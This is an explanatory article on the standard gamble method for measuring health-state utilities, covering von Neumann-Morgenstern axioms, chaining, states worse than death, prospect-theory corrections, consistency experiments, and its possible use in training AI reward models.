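# The Standard Gamble: Measuring Human Utilities with Lotteries, and Using Them to Train Value Models

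## How the standard gamble turns a choice about risk into a number

The standard gamble measures how good or bad an outcome is for a person. An interviewer offers the person a choice between a guaranteed middling outcome and a lottery that leads to either a better outcome or a worse one. The interviewer then varies the odds of the lottery until the person has no preference between the two options. The chance of the better outcome at that point, called the person's indifference probability, is the middling outcome's score. The method is based on the theory of choice under risk that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Health economists use it most, to score states of ill health, usually with full health as the better outcome and death as the worse one.

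### From a ranking to a scale

Choices that involve no risk give only a ranking. If a person prefers hay fever to migraine and migraine to blindness, that order doesn't show whether they consider migraine closer to hay fever or to blindness. Such data are ordinal, while cardinal data also show the size of the gaps. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that people's choices could never support more than a ranking. But choices between lotteries can also show the size of the gaps. A person who would accept a large risk of blindness to exchange migraine for hay fever must consider migraine much worse than hay fever, and the largest risk they would accept measures how much worse.

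*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) gives a general definition of the standard gamble. The best outcome, x⊤, and the worst, x⊥, are the anchor outcomes, with utilities set by convention to 1 and 0. The standard gamble is a lottery that yields x⊤ with probability p and x⊥ with probability 1 − p. If a person is indifferent between this lottery and getting some outcome x for certain, then u(x) = p. The values 1 and 0 are arbitrary, like the numbers a temperature scale assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water, but once they are set, every other outcome has a definite place on the scale.

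The formula holds only for a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions, called axioms, which von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out. An "option" below may be either an outcome or a lottery.

- Completeness: given any two options, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same goes for indifference.
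- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B though worse than A, and some other lottery between A and C is worse than B though better than C.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to a lottery with the same chance of B, provided that both lotteries otherwise lead to the same thing.

The textbook adds a fifth condition, reduction, which other presentations build into the definition of a lottery. Under reduction, a person cares only about the overall chances of the final outcomes, so a lottery whose prize is another lottery is worth the same to them as a single lottery with the odds multiplied out.

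A person who ranks an illness below full health and above death will keep the illness when the gamble's chance of full health is 0, because the gamble is then certain death. They will take the gamble when that chance is 1, because it is then certain full health. By completeness, the person can compare the two options at every chance in between, and by independence, each increase in the chance of full health makes the gamble better. The person therefore prefers the illness at every chance below some p* and the gamble at every chance above it.

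At p*, the person must be indifferent between the gamble and the illness, so p* is the indifference probability. Suppose they strictly preferred the gamble. Then, by continuity, they would also prefer some lottery between that gamble and death to the illness. But this lottery reduces to a gamble with a chance of full health slightly below p*, where the person is supposed to prefer the illness. The same argument in the other direction rules out a strict preference for the illness at p*.

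Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that a person who satisfies all the conditions ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The expected utility of the gamble at p* is p* × 1 + (1 − p*) × 0, which is p*. Since the person is indifferent between the gamble and the illness, the illness must also have a utility of p*.

In health, continuity is the axiom that most visibly fails. A person might prefer full health to hay fever and hay fever to death, yet refuse any chance of death, however small, to cure the hay fever. This person has no indifference probability. An interviewer who changes the odds one percentage point at a time could not tell this person from someone whose indifference probability is 0.999.

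A decision-maker using expected utility theory normally starts with utilities and works out which lottery to choose. In the standard gamble, the researcher starts with the choice and uses the theory to solve for the utility. If someone weighs probabilities differently than the theory assumes, as prospect theory holds that most people do, their answer will not equal their utility. Other lottery questions also depend on the theory, including the certainty equivalent, in which the odds stay fixed and the sure outcome varies. Varying the sure outcome works well for money, but an interviewer cannot make an illness slightly better or worse.

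### A chronic illness at 0.90

Suppose a person with a chronic illness can either live with it or accept a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them immediately. They would take the treatment at a 95% chance of success and refuse it at 85%. At 90%, with a 10% chance of death, the two options seem equally good to them. If full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, the utility of life with the illness is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90.

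Health economists want this number mainly for the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which combines length of life with its quality. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 8* (Brazier and Longworth, 2011) explains the unit for those who submit evidence to NICE, which appraises treatments for Britain's National Health Service. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a worse state counts as the value of that state. Ten years with the illness at 0.90 come to 9 QALYs and ten years in full health come to 10, so a safe cure at the start of the decade adds 1 QALY. The risky treatment offers a 90% chance of 10 QALYs and a 10% chance of none, so it also averages 9 QALYs, consistent with the person's indifference between the treatment and living with the illness.

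Small differences in the answer matter. Suppose a safe cure costs £20,000. If the illness scores 0.90, the cure gains one QALY over the ten years, so the health service pays £20,000 per QALY. If the person had settled at 0.95, the cure would gain only half a QALY, and the price per QALY would double.

Brazier and Longworth set out the further assumptions needed to multiply the value of a health state by the years spent in it, beyond those needed to obtain the value. The value must not depend on how long the state lasts, when it occurs, or what comes before and after it. Usually the person must also be risk-neutral about length of life, so that an even chance of twenty years or none is worth ten years for certain. In 2011, NICE preferred a set of values from the time trade-off, a method without risk in which people give up years of life in exchange for full health.

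### How an interviewer finds the indifference point

Few people could name 0.90 without help, so most interviews find it through a series of easier choices. In each step, as Braziunas and Boutilier describe it, the interviewer fixes p and asks whether the person prefers the sure outcome to the gamble. If the person says yes, the utility of the sure outcome is at least p; otherwise it is below p. Each answer narrows the range of possible utilities.

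*Standard Gamble Interview Script* contains the full wording of one such interview. The respondent first sorts the health states from most to least favourable. The interviewer then shows a chance board with two choices. Choice A is to stay in the health state. Choice B is a gamble, shown as a circle with a yellow part for the chance of perfect health and a blue part for the chance of death. The practice question describes a leg injury that leaves a limp and an operation that fixes the leg in 90 of every 100 patients but kills the other 10. Nobody can know beforehand which group they will be in. To check that the respondent understands, the interviewer changes the circle to half yellow and half blue and asks where an imaginary spinning arrow would probably stop.

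The real questions start with the extremes. The person in the example accepts a 100% chance of perfect health and keeps the illness when the alternative is certain death. The interviewer then tries a 95% chance of perfect health, and the person gambles. At 5%, the person keeps the illness. At 90%, the person finds it too hard to choose, so the interviewer records 0.90. If the person had kept the illness at 90%, the interviewer would have tried 91%, 92% and so on up to 94%, to locate the switch to within one percentage point.

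This alternation between high and low probabilities is called ping-pong. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire in patients* (Blome, Kähler and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with top-down titration, in which the interviewer starts with a high chance of full health and lowers it in steps until the respondent refuses the gamble. Titration can also start low and go up. *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* used this bottom-up form because earlier respondents had reportedly struggled with ping-pong, and its website blocked contradictory replies, such as accepting a gamble and then refusing it at better odds.

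Two other formats don't use a sequence of choices. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, showed 302 members of the British public all the choices at once, in a table of eleven rows where the chance of death fell from 100% to 0% in steps of ten percentage points. In each row, respondents marked which side they preferred or that they were indifferent. The format suits an online survey, but if someone switches between two rows without marking indifference, their utility is known only to within a tenth. Blome and colleagues asked 150 melanoma patients just one question per state, on paper, about the highest risk of sudden painless death they would accept to avoid the side effects of a treatment. Subtracting that risk from 1 gives the utility.

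Many of these procedures use visual aids to help respondents understand what, for example, a 7% chance of death means. The software in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* drew a grid of 100 faces and blacked out the number who would die. *The Estimation of a Preference-Based Measure of Health from the SF-36* (Brazier, Roberts and Deverill, 2002) used a chance board from a team at McMaster University in Canada, which shows the odds both as figures and as a pie chart. The board also directs the interviewer to the next question based on the last answer, so that interviewers don't each make up their own sequence. In theory, the sequence of questions should not affect a person's final answer, but the experimental evidence is mixed.

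### Chaining, for mild and temporary states

Death is hard to use as the worst outcome in a gamble about a minor health problem. Robinson and colleagues wanted a value for an epileptic seizure that affects a single day, but judged that respondents could not sensibly weigh one day of illness against dying. Mild chronic conditions are also difficult. If people would accept less than a 1% risk of death, or none at all, to avoid hay fever, a stiff shoulder or slight hearing loss, then all three score close to 1 and are hard to tell apart.

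One remedy is to use other anchors. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, a 2025 study of breast reconstruction, the interviewer offered a choice between a good reconstruction for certain and a gamble between an excellent and a poor one. The resulting scale runs from 0 for a poor result to 1 for an excellent one. It doesn't measure how a poor reconstruction compares with death, so nobody can multiply these scores by years of life and compare the total with another disease's. Changing the top anchor has similar consequences. In the melanoma questionnaire, the good outcome of the gamble spared patients only the side effects, so Blome and colleagues caution that a score of 1 means life without those side effects, which is less than full health.

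Chaining gets back to the common scale with a second gamble. The researcher picks an intermediate state, worse than any of the mild states but better than death, and each respondent answers two kinds of question:

1. The intermediate state for certain, against a gamble between full health and death. The indifference probability is the utility of the intermediate state, H_A.
2. The mild state for certain, against a gamble between full health and the intermediate state. Call the indifference probability here p.

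The utility of the mild state is then p + (1 − p) × H_A, where H_A is the utility of the intermediate state. Suppose a respondent gives the intermediate state a utility of 0.30 and is indifferent between the seizure and a second gamble with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of the intermediate state. The utility of the seizure is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86.

The axioms justify this. A respondent who values the intermediate state at 0.30 is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 30% chance of full health and a 70% chance of death. By independence, the researcher can substitute that gamble for the intermediate state in the second question. By reduction, the two stages then combine into a single gamble with an 86% chance of full health and a 14% chance of death. A person who obeys the axioms would therefore also have reached 0.86 in a direct gamble against death.

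An error in the value of the intermediate state carries over into every state chained to it, multiplied by 1 − p. In the seizure survey, the average respondent put the intermediate state at 0.318, but its value was 0.100 in the value set that NICE recommended. With p at 0.80, the seizure's value is 0.86 using the first figure and 0.82 using the second. With p at 0.40, the gap would be three times as wide.

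*A survey of population-based utility scores for cervical cancer prevention* applied the same two stages to nine temporary conditions, with early cervical cancer as the intermediate state and a return to normal health after twelve months. Brazier and colleagues chained every state in their survey. Their respondents compared five states with a gamble between full health and the worst state in the classification, nicknamed "the pits". In a sixth question, they valued the pits relative to death. Chaining might help because, in an earlier pilot, many people would consider the gamble only if the chance of full health was above 95%, the highest the board offered. With the pits in place of death, the same board can measure higher values. A respondent who puts the pits at 0.40 and switches at 95% values the state at 0.97.

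### States worse than death

Some respondents think that certain states are worse than being dead, and for them the usual question makes no sense, since both outcomes of the gamble would be improvements on the sure thing. The interviewer then rearranges the options. Death becomes the certain outcome, and the gamble offers full health with probability p and the dreaded state otherwise. At indifference the expected utility of the gamble equals that of death:

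p × 1 + (1 − p) × u = 0, and so u = −p / (1 − p).

A person who would need a 50% chance of full health to take the gamble gives the state a value of −1. Someone who would need an 80% chance gives it −4, and someone who would need a 99% chance gives it −99. Values can't go above 1 but have no lower limit, so a few people with strong views can pull a whole survey's average below zero.

For this reason many researchers record −p instead, which cannot fall below −1. Brazier and colleagues did so but conceded that the rule has no theoretical support. If −0.8 replaces −4 for the person who held out for 80%, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.64, although that person had judged it no better than death, which is worth 0. The rescaled figure is convenient for averaging, but it is no longer a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The damage in that survey is limited because only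 245 of the 3,518 usable values were negative, according to a reanalysis of the same data in Kharroubi (2018), *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based*.

Robinson, Spencer and Moffatt (2014), in *A framework for estimating health state utility values within a discrete choice*, use the same question for states better and worse than death by making both options risky. One treatment carries a fixed chance of the bad state and the other a chance of death, and both otherwise restore normal health. The respondent sets the chance of death so that the two treatments seem equally good. Suppose a respondent matches a 20% chance of the state with a 40% chance of death. If death has utility 0 and normal health 1, then 0.2u + 0.8 = 0.6, so the state's utility u is −1. A respondent who matches a 90% chance of a milder state with a 20% chance of death gives that state a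 utility of about 0.78. The interviewer does not need to find out beforehand whether the respondent considers a state better or worse than death.

### From single answers to value models

An interview can cover only a few outcomes, but people who use utilities usually need many more. So they fit a value model, a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number for how good it is.

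The survey by Brazier and colleagues, for example, was used to build a scoring formula for the SF-6D, which describes health on six dimensions (physical functioning, role limitations, social functioning, pain, mental health and vitality) with four to six levels on each. That makes 18,000 possible states, of which the respondents valued 249. In the simplest versions that Kharroubi fits, a regression estimates one term for every level below the best on each dimension, 25 in all. The score of any state is the starting value for full health plus the terms that apply to it. Researchers running a clinical trial can then calculate patients' utilities from their answers to the underlying health questionnaire, without asking them to consider any gambles.

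The other example is the reward model, which developers use to train or steer an AI system. Here the outcome is typically a response the system has written, and the developer trains the system to produce responses that the model scores highly. Developers commonly fit reward models to people's choices of the better of two responses.

Comparisons are ordinal data, which rank outcomes without measuring the gaps between them, and someone training a reward model has reason to want those gaps too. Imagine an AI agent that can give a cautious, moderately useful answer or attempt something that turns out excellent four times in five and harmful once in five. Everyone may agree that excellent is better than moderate and moderate better than harmful, but that ranking does not settle what the agent should do. If excellent is worth 1 and harmful 0, the attempt is worth 0.80, so the agent should be cautious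 if the moderate answer is worth 0.90 but make the attempt if it is worth 0.60. Reinforcement learning pushes a system towards the highest average reward, so the gaps between scores affect its behaviour even when the order is right. Statistical models can infer gaps from how consistently people choose one response over another, but people can all agree on a preference even when the difference is small. In a standard gamble, a person judges the trade-off itself and gives a number between fixed anchors, which a developer could use directly as a training target, the figure that the fitted model should reproduce. These numbers are useful only if a person who answers 0.90 would also choose among other gambles in line with that figure, and would give much the same answer a month later.

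## What theory says the answers measure

A person who satisfies the axioms will choose among other gambles in line with their indifference probabilities. But an answer of 0.90 may not mean that life with the illness is nine-tenths as good as full health. One respondent may insist on a 90% chance of full health because the illness hardly bothers them, and another because they hate risking their life.

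*Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) uses oranges to illustrate the problem. In its example, someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so economists would ordinarily call this person risk-averse. But the first three oranges may matter to them as much as the next five. If so, three oranges are halfway in value between none and eight, and the choice shows no dislike of risk.

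Dyer and Sarin use two functions to keep these apart. Riskless value, v, describes how strongly a person prefers one certain outcome to another, so a larger gap in v means a larger felt improvement. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, u, ranks lotteries. Both functions put certain outcomes in the same order, so u always rises with v, but not necessarily in a straight line. If the line is straight, the person is "relatively risk-neutral", and the two functions coincide when both are scaled from 0 to 1. If u rises steeply at first and then flattens, the person is "relatively risk-averse", and the utility of a middling outcome exceeds its riskless value on that scale.

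### Two patients who agree about an illness

Suppose Ann and Ben have the same chronic illness, and each feels that it leaves them 81% of the way from death to full health. Its riskless value is 0.81 for both. Ann is relatively risk-neutral, so her indifference probability is also 0.81. Ben is relatively risk-averse, and his utility is the square root of his riskless value, so his indifference probability is √0.81, or 0.90. Ann would accept up to a 19% risk of death for a cure and Ben only up to 10%, although they agree about how bad the illness is.

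Which number to use depends on the decision. Going by their gamble answers, the earlier example of a safe £20,000 cure for ten years of illness gains Ann 1.9 QALYs, at about £10,500 per QALY, and Ben 1 QALY, at £20,000. But both get the same improvement and neither takes any risk, so the riskless value seems fairer. Suppose instead that the treatment is an operation that restores full health in 85% of patients and kills the rest. Ann would have it and Ben would refuse. A doctor who used the riskless value of 0.81 for both would recommend it to both, against Ben's wishes.

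The main argument for keeping risk attitude in the number is that most medical decisions are more like the operation than the safe cure. Gafni (1994), in *The standard gamble method*, treats the gamble as a measure of preferences under uncertainty, for use in clinical decision analysis and in evaluating health programmes. Gafni also warns that users misread the answers when they supplement von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory with assumptions that the evidence does not support. Reading 0.90 as a riskless value would add such an assumption.

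### Whether utility and riskless value could be the same thing

The economist John Harsanyi thought that a scale built from choices between lotteries should match one built from comparing improvements. In his view, a person's preferences between lotteries ought to depend only on how strongly they feel about the outcomes, with no extra attitude to risk. As Dyer and Sarin recount, Daniel Ellsberg and others rejected this because the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk. The two scales have different foundations, so showing that they match would take a further argument.

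Sarin showed that the two scales match only if a person's ranking of improvements in one possible state of the world does not depend on what they would get in the others. For example, if a coin toss decides someone's health, how much they value curing a migraine if the coin lands heads must not depend on how ill they would be if it landed tails. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not imply this condition.

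Thoma (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, points out that the axioms imply that a consistent person's choices fit the pattern of maximising expected utility, but not that the utilities in that pattern measure how much the person values each outcome. Thoma imagines a patient who minds every day of an illness equally and can either shorten it by 45 days for certain or take an even chance of shortening it by 100 days. The gamble saves 50 days on average, but taking the 45 doesn't seem irrational. Ben's caution is also about the risk, since he feels the same as Ann about the outcomes themselves.

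Thoma wants health agencies to respect such caution. At present, analysts often take riskless values from the time trade-off and then choose the treatment with the most expected QALYs, which treats every patient as risk-neutral. If one treatment adds 2 QALYs for certain and another offers an even chance of 5 or none, they choose the second because it adds 2.5 QALYs on average, even if every patient would choose the first. Thoma cites a 1997 study in which Cher, Miyamoto and Lenert compared surgery for an enlarged prostate with watchful waiting. For an otherwise healthy 70-year-old man, surgery gave more expected QALYs. When they assumed mild to moderate risk aversion, waiting was the better choice, because the dangers of surgery come immediately.

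So a person can favour separating the two quantities and still want to keep both. Thoma wants analysts to measure risk attitudes separately and then include them in the calculation, or at least tell policymakers what risks individual patients face. That would solve the problem of Ann and Ben, because both would get a value of 0.81 for the safe cure, and Ben's caution would count only when he faced the operation.

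Riskless value is hard to observe. Dyer and Sarin consider asking people how much they would pay for each improvement, but this works only if the value of a change in health does not depend on how much money the person has, and the value of a change in money does not depend on the person's health. Otherwise the researcher has to ask people directly which of two improvements feels larger, and no choice can confirm their answer. In a standard gamble, people at least make a choice, though usually a hypothetical one.

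Dyer and Sarin also suggest a way to ask fewer lottery questions. They propose, as a hypothesis to test, that a person's relative risk attitude is the same whatever the outcomes are. For example, a car buyer might be able to answer lottery questions about cost but not about appearance. An analyst could work out how to convert the buyer's riskless value for cost into utility, then apply the same conversion to their riskless value for appearance. If the hypothesis held for health, an analyst could use a few gambles to convert a whole set of riskless values into utilities.

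An average across people is also hard to interpret. Dyer and Sarin prove that a group can both add up its members' utilities for risky options and add up their riskless values for options with certain outcomes only if every member is relatively risk-neutral. The average of Ann's 0.81 and Ben's 0.90 therefore mixes their shared view of the illness with their difference in caution, and the two cannot be separated using the average alone.

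### An attempt to express the answer in years

In 1989 the health economists Abraham Mehrez and Amiram Gafni proposed the healthy-years equivalent, which was supposed to be easier to understand than a utility while still reflecting patients' attitudes to risk. The interviewer first uses a standard gamble to find what chance of a long healthy life, with death as the alternative, the patient considers as good as living with their illness. The interviewer then asks how many healthy years for certain would be as good as that gamble.

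*A Criticism of Healthy-years Equivalents* (Wakker, 1996) showed that the second step removes the risk attitude that the first step brought in. Suppose Ann and Ben each expect 25 years with the illness and value every healthy year equally. Ann is indifferent between her illness and an 81% chance of 25 healthy years, and she would exchange that gamble for 20.25 healthy years, which is 81% of 25. Ben dislikes risk and judges gambles by the square root of the number of healthy years, so he insists on a 90% chance. He too would exchange his gamble for 20.25 healthy years, since √(20.25/25) is 0.90. His caution raises the chance he requires in the first step and lowers the number of certain years he accepts in the second, and the two effects cancel. The time trade-off would have given 20.25 directly.

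Mehrez and Gafni replied with an imaginary dialysis patient whose two-step answer is 8 healthy years and whose time trade-off answer is 11. They attributed one answer to a utility function and the other to a riskless value function. Wakker objected that the two functions can differ in the size of the differences between outcomes, but must rank riskless outcomes in the same order. A patient who considers 15 years on dialysis exactly as good as both 8 and 11 healthy years violates transitivity. So if real patients give different answers to the two methods, risk attitude in the sense of expected utility theory can't be the reason.

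### Four questions about lotteries

The standard gamble is one of several questions used to infer utilities from lotteries. In each, the researcher fixes all but one probability or outcome, and the respondent adjusts the remaining one until the options seem equally good.

| Question | What stays fixed | What the respondent adjusts | Result under expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | A gamble with chance p of the best outcome, otherwise the worst | The sure outcome | The sure outcome has utility p |
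| Probability equivalent (standard gamble) | The sure outcome and the two outcomes of the gamble | The chance p of the best outcome | The sure outcome has utility p |
| Lottery equivalent | A chance q of the middling outcome, otherwise the worst | The chance r of the best outcome in a second gamble, otherwise the worst | The middling outcome has utility r/q |
| Tradeoff method | The odds, the same in both gambles, and three of the four outcomes | The fourth outcome | Two such questions mark out equal steps in utility |

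In a certainty equivalent question, Ben might face an even chance of 25 healthy years or immediate death. He would trade this gamble for 6.25 healthy years for certain, because √(6.25/25) is 0.5, while Ann would want 12.5. The researcher can then find the number of years with a utility of 0.25 for Ben by replacing the 25 years in his gamble with 6.25, and the number with a utility of 0.75 by replacing death with 6.25 years.

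Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville devised the lottery equivalent in 1986 to deal with the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue an option that involves no risk. Their method makes both options risky. Suppose a respondent considers a 50% chance of living with a chronic illness as good as a 45% chance of full health, where the alternative in both cases is death. The utility of the illness is then 0.45/0.50, again 0.90.

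If a person obeys expected utility theory, all these questions must give the same utilities. In a 1985 experiment, however, Hershey and Schoemaker found systematically higher utilities from probability equivalents than from certainty equivalents, as described in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005). No relationship between utility and riskless value could explain this difference, because both questions measure the same u. Something other than the outcomes and their true odds must affect how people answer.

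### How the tradeoff method cancels probability weighting

One candidate is probability weighting, people's tendency to treat small chances as larger and large chances as smaller than they are. If someone treats a 90% chance as if it were 71%, then 0.90 overstates their utility. Correcting it would require knowing how that person weights probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to measure utility without knowing this.

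Their participants imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and having to choose between two operations. With the worse disease, the common operation would give them 5 more years of life and the new one only 2. With the milder disease, the common operation would give them 6 years and the new one some larger number. Participants stated the number, x₁, that made the operations equally attractive. The next question replaced the 6 years with x₁ and asked for a new number, x₂, and so on up to x₄.

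Let s be the weight that a participant gives to having the milder disease, whatever its actual probability. The worse disease then gets the weight 1 − s.

1. The first answer means that s × u(x₁) + (1 − s) × u(2) = s × u(6) + (1 − s) × u(5).
2. Collecting the terms for each disease gives s × [u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − s) × [u(5) − u(2)].
3. The second answer gives s × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − s) × [u(5) − u(2)] in the same way.
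4. The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. Dividing both by s leaves u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(6).

The weight cancels out. It still affects the answers, since a participant who largely disregards the milder disease will demand more extra years under it to make up for the 3 years lost under the worse one. But it affects every step equally, so the steps remain equal in utility. The researcher doesn't need to know the probability of the diseases, and the participants in this experiment had only a vague idea of it. The weight can't cancel in a standard gamble, because the respondent adjusts the probability itself and the weight changes with it.

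The method requires the milder disease to bring the longer life in every question, because in the versions of the theory that Wakker and Deneffe consider, the weight of an event depends on whether it brings the better or the worse outcome. The questions here meet this condition, since 2 and 5 years are both less than 6. The method also requires the outcomes whose utilities the researcher wants to be all gains or all losses, because people may weight probabilities differently for gains and losses. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, therefore describe the method as measuring utility for gains and losses separately.

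Forty-one participants gave usable answers, which averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years for x₁ through x₄. The first step up from 6 years is 5.3 years long and the last is 8.4, so later years add less utility than earlier ones. If 6 years has utility 0 and x₄ has utility 1, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ must have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Twenty of the participants also valued these three durations with standard gambles between 6 years and x₄. Their average indifference probabilities were 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875, all well above the utilities from the tradeoff method.

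In a second experiment, about investments whose returns depended on an election, the overshoot was smaller, with averages of 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793. The tradeoff method found similarly shaped utility functions for money and for years of life. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that people's greater caution about their lives than about money comes mostly from departures from expected utility. This counts against reading a high standard gamble answer as a considered attitude to risk. They suspect that, besides probability weighting, part of the cause is that people pay extra attention to whatever they are adjusting, so adjusting a probability makes the risk stand out.

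These were small groups of students, researchers and junior doctors, and the tradeoff questions always came first. Each answer feeds into the next question, so an early error affects all the later ones. The life-duration analysis excludes four people because no number of years would satisfy them at the last step.

Participants in effect reported that going from x₁ to x₂ was as large an improvement as going from 6 to x₁. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that the method might therefore connect utility with strength of preference, even though it uses only choices between gambles. The method is less convenient for illnesses because there may be no illness of exactly the right severity to balance a pair of gambles.

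### The utility behind an answer of 0.90

A researcher who keeps the standard gamble can try to correct its answers. This requires a theory of how people really respond, usually prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. Prospect theory differs from expected utility theory in three respects.

- Reference point: people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point.
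- Loss aversion: a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. A number L measures how much more.
- Probability weighting: a gain with probability p gets the weight w⁺(p), and a loss with probability p gets the weight w⁻(p).

For both weights, Tversky and Kahneman proposed the formula

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is somewhat smaller, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little, and the change happens at a probability between 0.30 and 0.40. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates in 1992 were γ = 0.61 for gains, γ = 0.69 for losses and L = 2.25.

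Consider the person with a chronic illness who was indifferent at a 90% chance of full health. Bleichrodt and colleagues argue that a respondent takes their reference point from the option that stays the same throughout the question. In a standard gamble this is the sure outcome, here life with the illness. If its utility is U, full health is a gain of 1 − U, and death is a loss of U. The gamble seems as good as the illness when the weighted gain exactly offsets the weighted loss:

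w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = L × w⁻(1 − p) × U

Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + L × w⁻(1 − p)]

Without probability weighting or loss aversion, this reduces to U = p, the ordinary standard gamble formula. With the 1992 estimates, the calculation for a stated 0.90 is as follows.

1. The weight of the 90% chance of full health is w⁺(0.90) = 0.938 / (0.938 + 0.245)^(1/0.61) = 0.712.
2. The weight of the 10% chance of death is w⁻(0.10) = 0.204 / (0.204 + 0.930)^(1/0.69) = 0.170.
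3. Loss aversion raises the weight of death to 2.25 × 0.170 = 0.383.
4. The utility of the illness is 0.712 / (0.712 + 0.383) = 0.65.

Probability weighting and loss aversion contribute about equally, and either one alone would lower the utility to about 0.80. At 0.65, a health service would calculate that a patient loses 3.5 QALYs over ten years of the illness instead of 1, and that the £20,000 cure costs about £5,700 per QALY.

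The result depends on the reference point. If the respondent counts from death, both the illness and full health are gains, so loss aversion doesn't apply and the utility is w⁺(0.90), or 0.71. If they count from full health, both the illness and death are losses. Loss aversion then multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the utility is 1 − w⁻(0.10), or 0.83. The same formulas apply to other answers.

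| Stated indifference probability | Utility if the sure outcome is the reference point | Utility if death is the reference point | Utility if full health is the reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The correction changes the gaps between outcomes as well as their levels. With the sure outcome as the reference point, the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 more than doubles, from 0.05 to 0.11, and the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 nearly quadruples, from 0.04 to 0.15. Fitting a value model to the raw answers would therefore understate the differences between mild conditions, and changing the unit would not correct this.

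The lottery equivalent is less sensitive to probability weighting, because the weights on its two sides partly offset each other. If a respondent whose reference point is death matches a 50% chance of the illness with a 45% chance of full health, the utility is w⁺(0.45)/w⁺(0.50), or 0.94. The uncorrected figure of 0.90 is off by 0.04, compared with 0.19 for a standard gamble answer of 0.90 with the same reference point.

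Prospect theory does not specify the reference point. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, note that it may be what a person has, what they expect or what would satisfy them, and that it may vary between people and situations. A patient who has lived with an illness for years could easily use life with the illness as the reference point. A healthy member of the public who imagines the illness for a survey might use full health instead, and the same answer would then need a much smaller correction.

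The other inputs to the correction are uncertain too. The 1992 figures are medians and may not describe any particular respondent. Bleichrodt and colleagues found weaker probability weighting in their own experiment on health. With their median estimates for one illness lasting 24 years (γ = 0.79 for gains, γ = 0.80 for losses and L = 2.00), a stated 0.90 corresponds to a utility of 0.74. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, defend loss aversion against several papers in which it seemed to disappear at low stakes. Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, conclude that the theory as a whole would have to explain their data much better to deserve to be taken seriously. The direction of the correction seems more reliable than its exact size.

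It is also debatable how much the correction should remove from a patient's answer. With the corrected utility of 0.65, an expected utility calculation would recommend the risky treatment at any chance of success above 65%, although this patient has just refused it at 85%. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001), which proposed the correction, uses expected utility to work out the best decision and prospect theory to describe the biases in people's answers. It recommends the corrected utility over the raw one if an interviewer can't resolve those biases in conversation with the respondent.

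Some philosophers would not call all of this bias. Thoma points to Lara Buchak's theory, in which a rational person may give the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities. If Buchak is right, probability weighting can be a legitimate attitude to risk. The utility of the illness would still be lower than 0.90, but the decision rule would have to include the patient's own weights, and its result would then match their refusal at 85%. Loss aversion is harder to defend this way, since it can make a person's choice depend on whether they count gains and losses from the illness or from death, even when the outcomes and odds are the same.

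## Experiments on whether the method agrees with itself

If a person obeys expected utility theory, every version of the standard gamble should give the same utility for an illness, apart from random error. The interviewer can put different outcomes in the gamble, describe an operation by its failures instead of its successes, or start with bad odds instead of good ones. For more than forty years, researchers have tested this by changing one such feature and comparing the answers. They can detect a problem without knowing anyone's true utility, because at most one of two different numbers can be right.

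### Changing the outcomes of the gamble

Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues (1982), in *The Measurement of Patients’ Values in Medicine*, asked 64 patients to value a set of health states twice. The outcomes of the first gambles were perfect health or death, and the outcomes of the later ones were other health states. Changing the outcomes significantly changed the patients' values, and the researchers concluded that the standard gamble is internally inconsistent. This is a direct problem for chaining, which relies on the two kinds of gamble giving the same result.

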